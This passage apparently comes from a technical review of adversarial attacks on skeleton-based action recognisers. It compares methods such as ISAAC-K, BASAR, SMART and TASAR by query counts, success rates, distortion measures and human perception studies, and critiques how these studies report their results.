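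A hard-label attacker could also use SMART's acceleration penalty, since computing it requires only the original and perturbed skeletons. For example, before querying the model, ISAAC-K could reject a reversal that adds too much acceleration. This check would catch the jumps in the middle of a block boundary that the TDC score misses.

Chang and colleagues question the approach of comparing an adversarial recording with its original. Natural movements are sparse among all possible sequences of joint positions, so a sequence very close to a natural one may be unnatural. On this view, small differences in length, position and acceleration do not guarantee a natural result.

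Their alternative uses a diffusion model, a network that learns what natural movement looks like by training to remove noise from recordings. The attack adds noise to the original recording and changes this noisy version instead of the joint positions. One part of the calculation preserves the original content, while another uses the diffusion model to steer the result towards movements common in the training data. To limit unwanted changes, the attack removes noise in a single step instead of the usual long series.

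Chang and colleagues report that this lowered the quality of the movement less than earlier attacks did, in tests on four recognisers with HDM05, NTU 60 and 100STYLE, a high-quality motion dataset. The method treats the movement as a whole, so it does not leave chosen joints unchanged. A sparse attacker might instead use a diffusion model to check finished perturbations, but the model may assign a low likelihood to changes that affect only some joints.

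### Sparse in joints or sparse in frames

An attack can also be sparse in time, changing only some frames. This works better for video than for skeletons. *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (2018) describes white-box attacks on networks that recognise actions from the movement of pixels between video frames. The simplest version changes every frame in a single step, while the iterative versions are designed to leave some frames unchanged.

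Wang, Sha and Yang (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Sparse Black-box Adversarial Attack on Video Recognition Models*, choose key frames without access to the victim model's internals. Their attacker sees the top label and its probability, more than ISAAC-K's attacker sees. The attack starts with the difference between the original video and one with another label, restricted to the most eye-catching 60% of each frame. A trained network then removes frames from the perturbation one at a time, starting with those it scores as least important. It stops when removing another frame would restore the correct label, and the frames left are the key frames.

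Choosing frames and regions in this way reduced the average number of queries in untargeted attacks on the video network C3D with the dataset UCF-101 to 4,173, compared with 13,306 for the same type of search on every pixel. The sparse attack left about 70% of the pixels unchanged, which means that if it altered 60% of each key frame, it changed about eight of the 16 frames in a clip. Training the network that selects frames took about another 17,600 queries for untargeted attacks, but an attacker can reuse the network on many videos.

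*Towards Decision-based Sparse Attacks on Video Recognition* (2023) presents V-DSA, a hard-label attack that is sparse in pixels instead of frames. It changes a small number of pixels in each frame, keeps that number balanced between frames, and uses the movement in the video to link the altered pixels from one frame to the next. Keeping the perturbation coherent over time is meant to make it less noticeable. ISAAC-K similarly moves the same joints in every frame.

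Altering fewer frames can make an attack on skeleton data easier to see, because the data are joint positions. Changing a wrist's coordinates in one frame makes the wrist jump out of place and back, whereas the same shift in every frame adds no acceleration. Isolated changes are less risky in video, where a slight change in brightness in one frame does not move anything and the surrounding pixels and frames help to hide it.

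Changing a single frame may also have little effect on the recogniser. ST-GCN averages over the whole recording, so one altered frame has to outweigh many normal ones. SkateFormer uses only 64 frames, so if the recording is longer, the altered frame might not be among them.

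## Success rates and query counts

When any wrong label will do, ISAAC-K nearly always succeeds, usually within a few dozen queries. Cao and colleagues tested it on eight graph networks and two transformers, Hyperformer and SkateFormer, using 500 randomly chosen sequences from each dataset. An attack counted as successful if it produced a wrong label within 2,000 queries and a distance limit of 0.4. They compared ISAAC-K only with BASAR, because no other black-box attack on skeletons had public code.

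The table gives success rates on three-dimensional skeletons, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Victim model | NTU 60: BASAR | NTU 60: ISAAC-K | NTU 120: BASAR | NTU 120: ISAAC-K | NW-UCLA: BASAR | NW-UCLA: ISAAC-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-AAGCN | 97% (134) | 99% (30) | 79% (109) | 97% (31) | – | – |
| CTR-GCN | 92% (152) | 99% (27) | 93% (107) | 98% (34) | – | – |
| DG-STGCN | 94% (160) | 99% (38) | 93% (215) | 100% (43) | – | – |
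| MS-G3D | 89% (92) | 99% (27) | 75% (124) | 98% (35) | – | – |
| ST-GCN | 93% (135) | 100% (20) | 98% (117) | 100% (23) | – | – |
| ST-GCN++ | 92% (172) | 100% (35) | 92% (131) | 98% (30) | – | – |
| TD-GCN | – | – | – | – | 58% (193) | 91% (23) |
| LA-GCN | – | – | – | – | 64% (320) | 100% (32) |
| Hyperformer | 64% (49) | 89% (28) | 80% (177) | 88% (22) | 71% (205) | 91% (32) |
| SkateFormer | 60% (94) | 88% (75) | 75% (114) | 83% (48) | 14% (329) | 97% (50) |

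On two-dimensional NTU skeletons, ISAAC-K succeeded at least 99% of the time against each of the five models tested, with 17 to 24 queries on average. BASAR's success rate on the same skeletons ranged from 60% to 100%, with 25 to 84 queries. ISAAC-K used fewer queries than BASAR in all 30 comparisons. It had a higher success rate in 27 of them and the same rate in the other three.

With 500 sequences, a success rate of 88% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. A gap of one or two points between models may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between 88% and 99% is not.

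The NW-UCLA sample is harder to interpret. Cao and colleagues count 1,494 sequences in that dataset and reserve one of its three camera views for testing. If each camera recorded the same number, the test view has only 498. The sample of 500 therefore either covers almost the whole test view or includes recordings the models were trained on.

### Why some models are harder to fool

On both NTU datasets, ISAAC-K failed more often against the two transformers (11% to 17% of sequences) than against any graph network (at most 3%). Cao and colleagues do not explain the gap.

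The attack may do worse against the transformers because its key joints came from ST-GCN, a graph network, and the transformers rely on different joints. On NW-UCLA, where the joint ranking came from SkateFormer itself, the attack on SkateFormer succeeded 97% of the time. But a poor joint ranking cannot explain why BASAR, which uses no surrogate, also did much worse on NTU 60 against the transformers (60% and 64%) than against the graph networks (89% to 97%).

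Data preparation might affect the results. The public toolbox that supplied trained models dates from 2022, two years before SkateFormer, so at least that transformer probably came with its own training code. If that code scales the coordinates differently, the same limit of 0.4 allows a different amount of movement.

Other results suggest that transformers are not robust in general. On NW-UCLA, Hyperformer was no harder for ISAAC-K to attack than the graph network TD-GCN, and it was the easiest of the four models for BASAR to attack. When Diao and colleagues tested their transfer-based attack, TASAR, SkateFormer was the hardest target for three of the four surrogates on NTU 60, but for none of them on NTU 120.

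ISAAC-K fooled ST-GCN most easily, succeeding on 100% of sequences, to the nearest percent, in all four NTU tests. Using ST-GCN as the surrogate may have helped. ST-GCN was also the least accurate graph network in each test, so ordinary recordings may lie closer to its decision boundary. Running ISAAC-K with a different surrogate would separate these explanations, but Cao and colleagues compared only which joints each surrogate selects.

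Attacks on ST-GCN took 17 to 23 queries on average. Judging by the targeted tests, the first binary search uses about 15 of these, which leaves few for trying other directions. Many of these attacks therefore probably succeeded with the starting direction, in which every key joint shifts the same way.

Diao and colleagues suggest that a model's inputs affect how easily an attacker can fool it. BASAR needed slightly larger changes to fool MS-G3D than ST-GCN, which they attribute to MS-G3D's use of bones. Bones describe how joints move relative to one another, and a perturbation has to be large enough to break that pattern. Fooling SGN, which also encodes joint type, took the largest changes. Cao and colleagues' results only partly support the point about bones. On three-dimensional skeletons, BASAR succeeded less often against MS-G3D than against ST-GCN. On two-dimensional skeletons, it succeeded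 equally often against both on NTU 60, but more often against MS-G3D on NTU 120 (100%, versus 66% for ST-GCN).

### The comparison with BASAR

BASAR's success rate ranges from 14% to 98% in the table above, but Diao and colleagues report 100% for every model and dataset they tested because they set no distance limit, and without one BASAR cannot fail. Cao and colleagues count an attack as a failure if the result is still outside the limit after 2,000 queries.

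The 2,000-query cap stops BASAR early. Diao and colleagues allow up to 2,000 rounds for an untargeted attack on NTU 60, and each round takes at least three queries, so the cap covers at most a third of a full run.

The distance limit also suits ISAAC-K better. BASAR was designed to reduce the l2 norm, and Cao and colleagues converted it to the l-infinity norm so that both attacks faced the same limit, under which no coordinate may move more than 0.4. Suppose BASAR starts from a kick and moves it back toward the original recording of drinking until only one coordinate of one foot differs, by 0.5 in a single frame. Both norms are 0.5, so the attack fails. If ISAAC-K moves all 3,456 key coordinates by 0.3, it stays within the limit and succeeds, even though its l2 norm is about 17.6, or 35 times that of BASAR's failed attempt.

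Plain RayS, without key joints or constraints, would have been a more informative baseline. In earlier tests by Diao and colleagues, it fooled models on at least 95% of NTU 60 recordings under a distance limit one-eighth of ISAAC-K's, if both limits use the same scale. ISAAC-K's advance is therefore its low query count, which its looser limit probably explains in part.

Cao and colleagues also left out QESAR, a 2023 black-box attack designed to use fewer queries than BASAR. They say its code is not public and its paper does not explain the constraints well enough for others to reproduce the attack. They add that QESAR still needs about 1,000 queries, compared with tens for ISAAC-K.

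Those two figures may not be comparable. BASAR's count fell from thousands to hundreds or fewer in Cao and colleagues' tests, probably because it could stop at the distance limit, and QESAR's might fall in the same way. The comparison also omits FGDA-GS, another 2023 attack, which according to Diao and colleagues estimates the signs of the gradient to save queries.

### Averages that leave out failures

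Cao and colleagues average the number of queries over successful attacks only. This can make a weak attack look efficient, because the average leaves out the hard recordings on which it fails. In the example below, two attacks each try five recordings with a cap of 2,000 queries.

| Recording | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 |
| 4 | 400 | Fails |
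| 5 | 1,000 | Fails |
| Success rate | 100% | 60% |
| Average over successes | 298 | 60 |
| Average with each failure counted as 2,000 | 298 | 836 |

By the usual average, attack B looks five times cheaper, although it needs twice as many queries on every recording that both attacks solve.

The same thing happens in the published results. BASAR's lowest average on three-dimensional NTU 60 skeletons is 49 queries, against Hyperformer, where it failed on 36% of sequences. Against MS-AAGCN it averaged 134 queries but failed on only 3%. If p is the success rate and AQ the published average, the average with failures counted at the cap is

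p · AQ + (1 − p) · 2,000

This gives about 752 queries for Hyperformer and 190 for MS-AAGCN, which reverses their order. ISAAC-K's averages also rise, from 75 to 306 for SkateFormer and from 30 to 49 for MS-AAGCN. These are upper estimates because a search that gets stuck may stop before the cap.

The published average query counts likely understate ISAAC-K's advantage over BASAR. ISAAC-K succeeded at least as often in every test, so its averages probably include more of the hard recordings.

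Cao and colleagues do not say whether they removed sequences that the model already misclassified. Hyperformer's accuracy on NTU 120 was only 70.2%, so about 150 of 500 random sequences would have been misclassified before any attack. If these were counted as successes, they would raise the success rate and lower the average number of queries. Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto avoided this problem in their bone-length attack by using only recordings that the model had classified correctly.

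### Attacks that use no queries

A transfer-based attack sends no trial sequences to the victim model, but its success is much harder to predict. Diao and colleagues used SMART to build perturbations on two surrogates and tested them on three other models. The surrogates were HRNN, a recurrent network that processes a recording frame by frame, and 2s-AGCN, a graph network with separate streams for joints and bones. The table gives the success rates for untargeted attacks.

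| Victim model | HDM05, from HRNN | HDM05, from 2s-AGCN | NTU 60, from HRNN | NTU 60, from 2s-AGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 66.87% | 86.10% | 89.25% | 12.88% |
| MS-G3D | 86.88% | 88.73% | 99.33% | 3.08% |
| SGN | 89.25% | 0.41% | 98.25% | 97.75% |

Transfer success rates range from 0.41% to 99.33%, and no surrogate model is reliably better than the others. Perturbations generated on 2s-AGCN almost never fooled SGN on HDM05 but nearly always did on NTU 60. An attacker who cannot query the victim model therefore cannot know whether a perturbation will transfer. Diao and colleagues give no distance limit for these tests, so some of the high rates may reflect large perturbations.

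Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Hard No-Box Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition*, found much lower rates for SMART with a distance limit of 0.01. Only about 2% to 3% of attacks transferred between graph networks on NTU 60. The rate again depended on the surrogate. Perturbations built on a joints-only version of AGCN fooled MS-G3D 35% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those built on the two-stream version.

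Lu and colleagues also designed an attack that needs neither queries nor a trained recogniser. The attacker has only a collection of unlabelled recordings, and proceeds in three steps:

1. Train a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same recording and different outputs for different recordings. This groups similar movements together without labels.
2. Sort the recordings into 120 clusters and discard the ten closest to the recording under attack, since they may show the same action.
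3. Change the recording so that the network's output moves away from the original and towards the remaining clusters.

The gradient in the third step also accounts for how a change in one frame carries over into the next two, which keeps the movement smoother. With a limit of 0.01, the strongest version changed the label for 12% to 39% of NTU 60 recordings, depending on the victim model. On NTU 120 the range was 22% to 39%.

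These figures are not quite success rates because Lu and colleagues count every recording whose label changes, which would include a wrong label that becomes correct. They also trained the network on the test recordings they then attacked, whereas a real attacker might have to use recordings from elsewhere.

On NTU 60, ST-GCN was the hardest model to fool and SGN the easiest, almost the reverse of the order under other attacks. ISAAC-K fooled ST-GCN easily, and BASAR needed its largest changes to fool SGN. A model's resistance to one attack is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to another. Using bone data seemed to help against this attack, which changed the predicted label about half as often for the two-stream version of AGCN as for the joints-only version.

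Diao and colleagues designed TASAR (2025) to make transfer more dependable. They observed that slight changes to a skeleton recogniser's weights change its error sharply, more so than for an image model. A perturbation built on one recogniser may therefore exploit details that another does not share. TASAR attaches small extra networks to a trained surrogate, creates many slightly different versions of them, and follows the combined gradient, which favours perturbations that work on all the versions. It also uses Lu and colleagues' method of linking each frame to the next.

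With a limit of 0.01, TASAR fooled models other than the surrogate 35.5% of the time on average across the two NTU datasets, compared with 12.1% for SMART. On NTU 120, TASAR's average was 20% with ST-GCN as the surrogate and 40% with MS-G3D. The results therefore only partly support Diao and colleagues' argument against the common belief that transfer depends heavily on the surrogate.

The next table compares what each attacker needs, with results for three-dimensional NTU 60 skeletons. The figures for SMART come from the TASAR tests.

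| Attack | What the attacker needs | Average queries | Distance limit | Success, by victim model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISAAC-K | The victim's top label and a surrogate to rank joints | 20–75 | 0.4 | 88–100% |
| BASAR, as converted | The victim's top label and a recording with another label | 49–172 | 0.4 | 60–97% |
| TASAR | A surrogate's weights and labelled training data | 0 | 0.01 | 16–67% |
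| SMART, transferred | A surrogate's weights | 0 | 0.01 | 2–22% |
| Lu and colleagues | Unlabelled recordings | 0 | 0.01 | 12–39% |

The attacks that use queries succeed far more often, but their distance limit is also 40 times as large, if both limits are on the same scale. No published test uses a limit of 0.01 for ISAAC-K or 0.4 for TASAR, so it is unclear how much of the difference in success rate comes from the queries.

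The benchmark that accompanies TASAR runs ten attacks on seven recognisers and three datasets with the same preprocessing. All ten attacks use gradients, and none queries the victim model or perturbs only key joints. Adding ISAAC-K to the benchmark would allow a direct comparison.

### What a sound report should contain

The most useful result is a curve that shows the share of all attempted sequences fooled within a given number of queries. If q_i is the number of queries needed for sequence i, and n is the number of sequences attempted, the curve is

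S(q) = (number of sequences with q_i ≤ q) / n

Failed sequences are included in n but never in the numerator, so an attack cannot look better by failing on hard cases. In the example with five recordings, attack A succeeds on 60% within 50 queries and attack B on 20%. Within 1,000 queries, A reaches 100% and B 60%. Attack A's success rate is never lower than B's, although its published average query count would be five times as high.

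Cao and colleagues plot such curves for different numbers of joints and different distance limits, but their tables compare ISAAC-K with BASAR only by final success rate and average queries. Curves for both attacks would also show how the result depends on the query cap. If ISAAC-K's curve is nearly flat after 100 queries, a provider that lowered the cap far below 2,000 would still stop few attacks.

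A report should also give the model's accuracy on the chosen sequences before the attack, and leave out those it already misclassifies. For a sparse attack, the joint count should include any joints that move when the attack corrects bone lengths, not just those the search controls. The report should give both the largest and the typical displacement in centimetres. Readers could then tell whether success rates of 35% at a limit of 0.01 and 99% at a limit of 0.4 involve very different displacements or similar ones.

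## Whether people notice the change

An attack may also have to go unnoticed by a person who looks at the skeleton. Researchers judge how visible an attack is by computing how much it distorts the movement, or by showing sequences to viewers. Distortion measures are practical to compute for every attack, but a conspicuous change can score low, especially when the attack moves only some of the joints.

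### Four measures of distortion

For a recording x with T frames and N joints, and its attacked version x′, four common measures are:

- joint displacement: l = ‖x − x′‖₂ / T
- acceleration deviation: Δa = ‖ẍ − ẍ′‖₂ / (T · N)
- bone-length deviation: ΔB/B = the average of (B_i − B′_i) / B_i over all bones
- deviation of distances to the root joint: l_c = Σ_j | ‖x_j − x_c‖₂ − ‖x′_j − x′_c‖₂ |

Here ẍ is the joint acceleration, B_i is the length of bone i, and x_c is the position of the root joint, which is the upper spine in NTU skeletons. Diao and colleagues use the first three measures for BASAR, and Cao and colleagues use acceleration and distances to the root for ISAAC-K. Each published value is an average over many recordings.

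Joint displacement doesn't measure how a perturbation affects the shape of the body. In *Emotion Loss Attacking*, Liu, Xu and Zheng (2024) compared their white-box attack with a standard image attack on the same recogniser. Both changed NTU 60 recordings by an average l2 distance of 0.24. The image attack changed the angles between bones by 21.1% and bone lengths by 4.1%, while theirs changed them by 4.1% and 0.8%. Shifting the whole body also increases joint displacement, though a viewer would hardly notice the shift.

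Acceleration deviation increases with jitter but is zero for a steady shift of any size. Bone-length deviation does not change when a limb turns the wrong way without stretching. Its printed formula has no absolute value, so a bone that grows by 10% would cancel one that shrinks by 10%. The calculations probably included one, because the printed formula cannot exceed 100% and Diao and colleagues report 235% for the Boundary Attack.

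Cao and colleagues chose distances to the root so that a shift of the whole body would not count. But this measure can also understate how far ISAAC-K moves the joints. Suppose the root, the upper spine, is one of 18 key joints, and all 18 shift by 10 centimetres in the same direction. The distances between them stay the same, so only the seven unselected joints add to the score. Averaged over the 24 joints other than the root, the score is at most 2.9 centimetres, although the 25 joints moved by an average of 7.2 centimetres.

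The printed formula also adds up the changes at all the joints, although Cao and colleagues call the result an average. The highest value on three-dimensional NTU 60 skeletons is 0.24, for attacks on SkateFormer. If the unit is the metre, this means a change of 24 centimetres per joint if the value is an average, but only about one centimetre per joint if it is a sum.

### How averaging hides a sparse change

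Averaging over all joints makes a large change to one joint look small. The table shows four changes to a 25-joint recording of 64 frames at 30 frames per second.

| Change | Average displacement | Largest displacement | Average added acceleration | Largest added acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All joints shift by 1 cm throughout | 1 cm | 1 cm | 0 | 0 |
| One wrist shifts by 10 cm throughout | 0.4 cm | 10 cm | 0 | 0 |
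| One wrist shifts by 10 cm in one frame | 0.006 cm | 10 cm | 0.2 m/s² | 180 m/s² |
| All joints alternate between +1 mm and −1 mm | 0.1 cm | 0.1 cm | 3.6 m/s² | 3.6 m/s² |

Measured by average displacement, moving a wrist 10 centimetres out of place scores less than half as high as shifting the whole body by one centimetre. Measured by average acceleration, a wrist that jumps 10 centimetres and back scores far lower than a tremble of one millimetre. The published formulas square the changes before adding them, which gives large changes more weight. Even so, the jump would score only about 1.5 times as high as the tremble, although its largest acceleration is 50 times as high.

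The effect is weaker for ISAAC-K than for an attack on a single wrist, because ISAAC-K moves most joints. Reporting the largest change, or the average over only the joints that moved, would avoid the problem. All four measures also weight every joint equally, although Diao and colleagues found that moving the spine distorts the body more visibly than moving other joints. A measure could instead give some joints more weight.

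ISAAC-K changed acceleration less than BASAR did in 29 of 30 comparisons, all except SkateFormer on NTU 60. But its change in distances to the root was smaller in only 16 comparisons, equal in three and larger in 11, including SkateFormer on NTU 60, at 0.24 against 0.07. Cao and colleagues attribute the larger values to sparsity. ISAAC-K also succeeded more often than BASAR against SkateFormer, so its average there probably includes harder recordings.

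These numbers can be compared only within a paper. For BASAR's attacks on ST-GCN with NTU 60, Diao and colleagues report an acceleration deviation of 0.02 and Cao and colleagues report 3.14, although both papers print the same formula. The two groups may have used different units, and they stopped the attack at different points.

### Whether the measures match human judgement

Research on computer-generated movement suggests that simple joint errors are a poor guide to what people see. *PP-Motion* (2025) tested several measures on pairs of movements for which people had chosen the better one. The average joint error matched people's choices for 62.7% of pairs in one set and 58.4% in another, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A measure based on how much each joint's position varies matched 56.8% and 44.6%.

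*DisCoRD* (2024) compared two measures with viewers' rankings of naturalness. The average error in joint position had a correlation of only 0.18 with the rankings, compared with 0.48 for a measure based on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. This supports measuring how a joint moves as well as where it is. But these were generated movements, which can differ from real ones in many ways, and the correlations might be different for the smaller changes an attack makes.

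*Quality assessment of 3D human animation* (2025) notes that researchers have validated few measures for animated humans against human perception. One remedy is to learn the measure from people's choices. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) asked people to pick the best of several movements and trained a model, MotionCritic, on their answers. MotionCritic matched people's judgements much better than earlier measures did. A similar model trained on attacked skeletons could assess adversarial examples, although it would need many human judgements.

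### Three questions for viewers

"Do people notice?" can mean three things: whether the action stays the same, whether the movement looks natural on its own, and whether a viewer can tell it from the original in a direct comparison. A person who drinks with an elbow bent backwards is still drinking but looks unnatural. A smooth change from a kick to a wave may look natural but alters the action. A wave with the arm held slightly too high may still be a natural-looking wave, yet differ visibly from the original.

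People's answers to these questions are related, but not closely enough for one to replace another. *What is the Best Automated Metric for Text to Motion Generation?* (2023) asked viewers to rate how natural a generated movement looked and how well it matched a written description. The two ratings correlated at 0.63, so each explains only about 40% of the variation in the other.

Which question about the change matters most depends on who is looking. A guard who sees only the attacked skeleton cannot compare it with the original, so it only has to look natural, but an investigator with the original video can compare the two. Keeping the action recognisable to people can work against an attacker who is hiding a fall, because anyone who watches the skeleton will still see a person fall. Researchers test whether people still recognise the original action because an adversarial example should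 show that the recogniser made a mistake, and if the attack had really turned a fall into a wave, the label "waving" would be correct.

### The ISAAC-K study

Cao and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They accepted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95% and discarded answers given in under eight seconds, since every sequence lasted at least that long. The study had a task for each of the three questions:

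- Viewers matched the attacked movement to its original label 92.5% of the time.
- Their ratings of naturalness did not differ significantly (p = 0.08).
- When they had to pick out the real sequence, they were right 32.19% of the time.

The first result is good evidence that ISAAC-K usually preserves the meaning of an action. Viewers may have misread some actions because they were unclear even before the attack, so the proper comparison is with their accuracy on unaltered recordings.

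The naturalness result, with a p-value of 0.08, does not show that the movements looked equally natural. The p-value means that if the attack had no effect on naturalness, a difference at least this large would occur 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. For example, if the attacked sequences scored 0.25 points lower on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.143, the p-value would be 0.08 and the 95% confidence interval would run from a gain of 0.03 points to a loss of 0.53. The data would then be consistent with no loss or with a loss of half a point. With twice as many ratings and the same averages, the p-value would fall to about 0.01.

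To show that two sets of ratings are practically equal, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a difference matters, perhaps a quarter of a point. They would then need enough ratings to show that the true difference is smaller than that.

The 32.19% figure is well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two sequences. Even if each of the 80 participants judged only one pair, guessing would produce a result this low less than once in 500 tries. Participants could skip any question, so the score may be low because skipped questions were counted as wrong. A "can't tell" option, if there was one, would have a similar effect.

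If neither explanation applies, viewers could tell the sequences apart but tended to choose the attacked one as real. This would help an attacker, at least at first, but it would also mean the attack leaves a visible difference. A viewer who learned what to look for could reverse their answers and be right 68% of the time. A score close to 50% would be the best evidence that viewers can't tell the two sequences apart.

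### The BASAR and SMART studies

Diao and colleagues recruited 50 people to judge BASAR's untargeted attacks on HDM05. To test whether the attacked movements kept their meaning, they played one for six seconds and asked whether the original label or the one the recogniser gave after the attack described it better. Viewers chose the original label 79.64% of the time on average, but the rate depended on which recogniser was attacked.

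| Victim model | Joint displacement | Viewers chose the original label | Share who recognised the action, if the rest guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 0.13 | 88.13% | 76% |
| MS-G3D | 0.76 | 83.33% | 67% |
| SGN | 11.53 | 67.47% | 35% |

The last column corrects for lucky guesses. If 35% of viewers recognised the action and the other 65% guessed, about half of the guesses would be right, giving a total of 67.5%. By this estimate, most attacks on SGN left the action unclear. But some pairs of labels are hard to tell apart even in an unaltered skeleton, so the attack may not be responsible for every wrong answer. Joint displacement ranks the three models in the same order as the viewers' answers do, which suggests that it reflects very large differences in distortion.

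The naturalness test compared two versions of BASAR, with and without the step that makes the poses physically possible. Viewers found the version with this step more natural by a wide margin (85%, according to Diao and colleagues). This shows that the step helps, but not that the result looks as natural as a real recording.

For the direct comparison, viewers saw the original on the left and either the same recording or an attacked version on the right. They watched both twice and said whether they could see any difference. The attack went unnoticed 89.90% of the time. The rate was 94.63% with the correction for possible poses and 84.69% without it.

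Diao and colleagues took this three-part test from Wang and colleagues, who had used it on SMART with 41 people. Those viewers chose the original label 93.32% of the time and noticed no difference from the original 81.9% of the time. Diao and colleagues conclude that BASAR is harder to notice than SMART, citing the 80.83% of the time that SMART went unnoticed on HDM05. But Wang and colleagues give that figure for attacks on a single model, 2s-AGCN, which BASAR did not attack. On ST-GCN, which both attacks targeted, SMART went unnoticed 90% of the time, so the two attacks may be about equally hard to see.

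The rate for SMART fell to 42.22% on HRNN, a recurrent network, so an average over models can hide attacks that people usually notice. The rate for CIASA, the earlier white-box attack, varied just as much, from 32.22% on HRNN to 90% on ST-GCN.

Wang and colleagues also used the identical pairs to screen their viewers, discarding anyone who judged fewer than 80% of them correctly. This removes people who answer at random, but someone who always says "no difference" would get every identical pair right and make every attack look invisible. Including pairs with an obvious change would catch such viewers. Asking which of two sequences was attacked, instead of whether they differ, would avoid the problem, since always giving the same answer would score only 50%.

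### What noisy recordings hide

In a preliminary study, Diao and colleagues found that people struggled to tell whether an NTU sequence had been attacked because the original recordings were so noisy. Wang and colleagues left NTU out of their study because its skeletons jitter. Both groups instead showed viewers cleaner motion-capture data, on which a perturbation is easier to see.

Cao and colleagues tested ISAAC-K only on Kinect recordings, where a perturbation can pass for sensor jitter. Viewers may also rate the original recordings poorly for naturalness, which leaves less room for the attack to lower the ratings. The lack of a significant difference in their study may therefore be due as much to the recordings as to the attack.

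The result is still relevant to systems that use a Kinect, because the same noise could hide an attack there. It provides little evidence about systems with better sensors. Showing viewers the same attack on HDM05 would help separate the two effects. Researchers could also shift one joint in NTU recordings by known amounts and find the smallest shift that viewers reliably notice. If viewers missed a shift of 20 centimetres, their failure to notice ISAAC-K would be weak evidence that the attack is subtle.

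### An attack that aims for natural movement

Chang and colleagues blame the visible noise in earlier attacks on both comparison with a single original and the recogniser's gradients. The gradients point towards a different label and may lead to movements no person would make.

Their attack instead takes its directions from a diffusion model trained on labelled actions:

1. Choose a wrong label at random.
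2. Add the same level of noise to the original recording and to the current attacked version.
3. Remove a little of the noise from both with the diffusion model, telling it the true label for the original and the wrong label for the attacked version.
4. Use the difference between the two results to update the attacked version.
5. Check the recogniser's label, and repeat from step 2 with a new noise level until the label is wrong.

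The attack uses the victim model's output only to decide when to stop, so it doesn't need the model's gradients. In a stricter test on 100STYLE, a clean motion-capture dataset, the attack did not query the victim model until it had finished. It still succeeded 97.5% of the time on average, compared with 45.7% for TASAR.

### A measure of natural movement

To avoid comparison with the original, Chang and colleagues also propose a measure of naturalness that needs only the attacked movement:

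naturalness = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (d⁴J/dt⁴) dt

Here J(t) is a joint's position at time t, T is the recording's duration, and a lower score is better. The fourth derivative measures how quickly the jerk changes. Chang and colleagues reason that natural movement should score low because muscles activate smoothly.

The printed formula cannot be quite what they calculated. The integral of a fourth derivative depends only on the third derivative at the start and end, so shaking in between would not affect the result. The calculation presumably used absolute or squared values.

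The table shows the scores, with attack success rates in brackets. I-FGSM is a standard gradient attack from image research.

| Dataset | Chang and colleagues | SMART | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100STYLE | 16.4 (100%) | 111.3 (34%) | 169.3 (79%) |
| HDM05 | 184.5 (99.8%) | 991.5 (73%) | 1,284.6 (90%) |
| NTU 60 | 395.8 (100%) | 403.9 (68%) | 399.0 (95%) |

On the two motion-capture datasets, the new attack's score is at most a fifth of any other attack's. On NTU 60, its advantage over I-FGSM is less than 1%, and I-FGSM does better on another measure, which compares accelerations in the attacked and original recordings. Chang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the data. This suggests that noise in NTU recordings can hide an attack from computed measures as well as from viewers.

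The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SMART. Every attack ran for up to 2,000 steps against recognisers with a defence that adds random noise. Wang and colleagues designed SMART for at most 300 steps and no such defence. The extra steps may have added distortion.

The measure is very sensitive to fine shaking. At 30 frames per second, a joint that alternates between +1 and −1 millimetre has a fourth derivative of about 13,000 m/s⁴. A hand that waves smoothly once a second, 30 centimetres to each side, peaks at about 470 m/s⁴. The shaking therefore scores at least 28 times as high as the wave, though viewers might hardly see it. A frozen skeleton gets a perfect score, and an energetic jump gets a worse score than a slow walk. The jerk-based measure in *DisCoRD* avoids this by penalising movement that is either too smooth or too rough.

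The measure has a more serious weakness when applied to a sparse attack, because a constant shift does not change the score. An attacker could hold an elbow 20 centimetres out of place throughout a recording and the naturalness score would stay the same. ISAAC-K probably shifts its key joints in long, steady stretches, so it could score well while producing distorted poses.

Chang and colleagues describe the measure as aligned with human perception, but they support this mainly with the argument about muscles. They also had volunteers look at batches of original and attacked movements with the same label and pick those most likely to have been attacked. Volunteers picked the new attack's movements least often, which agrees with the measure's ranking of the attacks. However, Chang and colleagues do not state how many people took part or calculate how closely the measure's scores match individual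 judgements.

The test also doesn't establish whether the attacked movements still show the original action. This matters more for this attack than for most, because it steers a recording towards what the diffusion model has learned about another action. If it steers far enough, the movement may look entirely natural because it now shows that other action, and the recogniser's new label would be right. A movement that had changed this much might stand out in a batch with the original label, so the volunteers' choices are some evidence that this didn't happen. Asking them to name the action would test this directly.

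## Changing joints the action does not need, and attacks through the camera

ISAAC-K makes small changes to the joints that matter most to the label. An attacker can instead leave those joints alone and change the others a lot. A person drinking water is still drinking whether they stand, sit or kneel. Cao and colleagues argue that a robust recogniser should therefore keep the label "drinking water" in all three positions, even if nobody in its training data kneels to drink.

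### Perturbing one part of the body

Liu, Akhtar and Mian used CIASA's localised mode in one white-box attack to move only the eight leg joints of a person cheering, by up to 0.08 per coordinate. ST-GCN labelled the result "kicking" with 93.2% confidence, compared with 99.4% when the attack made smaller changes to every joint. Cheering mainly involves the arms, so viewers have little reason to watch the legs.

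The next table breaks down CIASA's success rates on NTU 60 for the four regions it attacked separately, with a distance limit of 0.04.

| Region | Unseen performers | Unseen camera view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8% | 85.2% |
| 2 | 93.3% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 61.3% | 60.0% |
| 4 | 83.3% | 81.7% |

Liu, Akhtar and Mian attribute the higher rates in regions 1 and 2 to the many NTU actions that mainly use the upper body. Avoiding the joints the action uses therefore makes the attack harder, though it still succeeds in most cases. It also requires larger changes than when CIASA could move every joint, where a limit of 0.012 was enough for a success rate above 99%.

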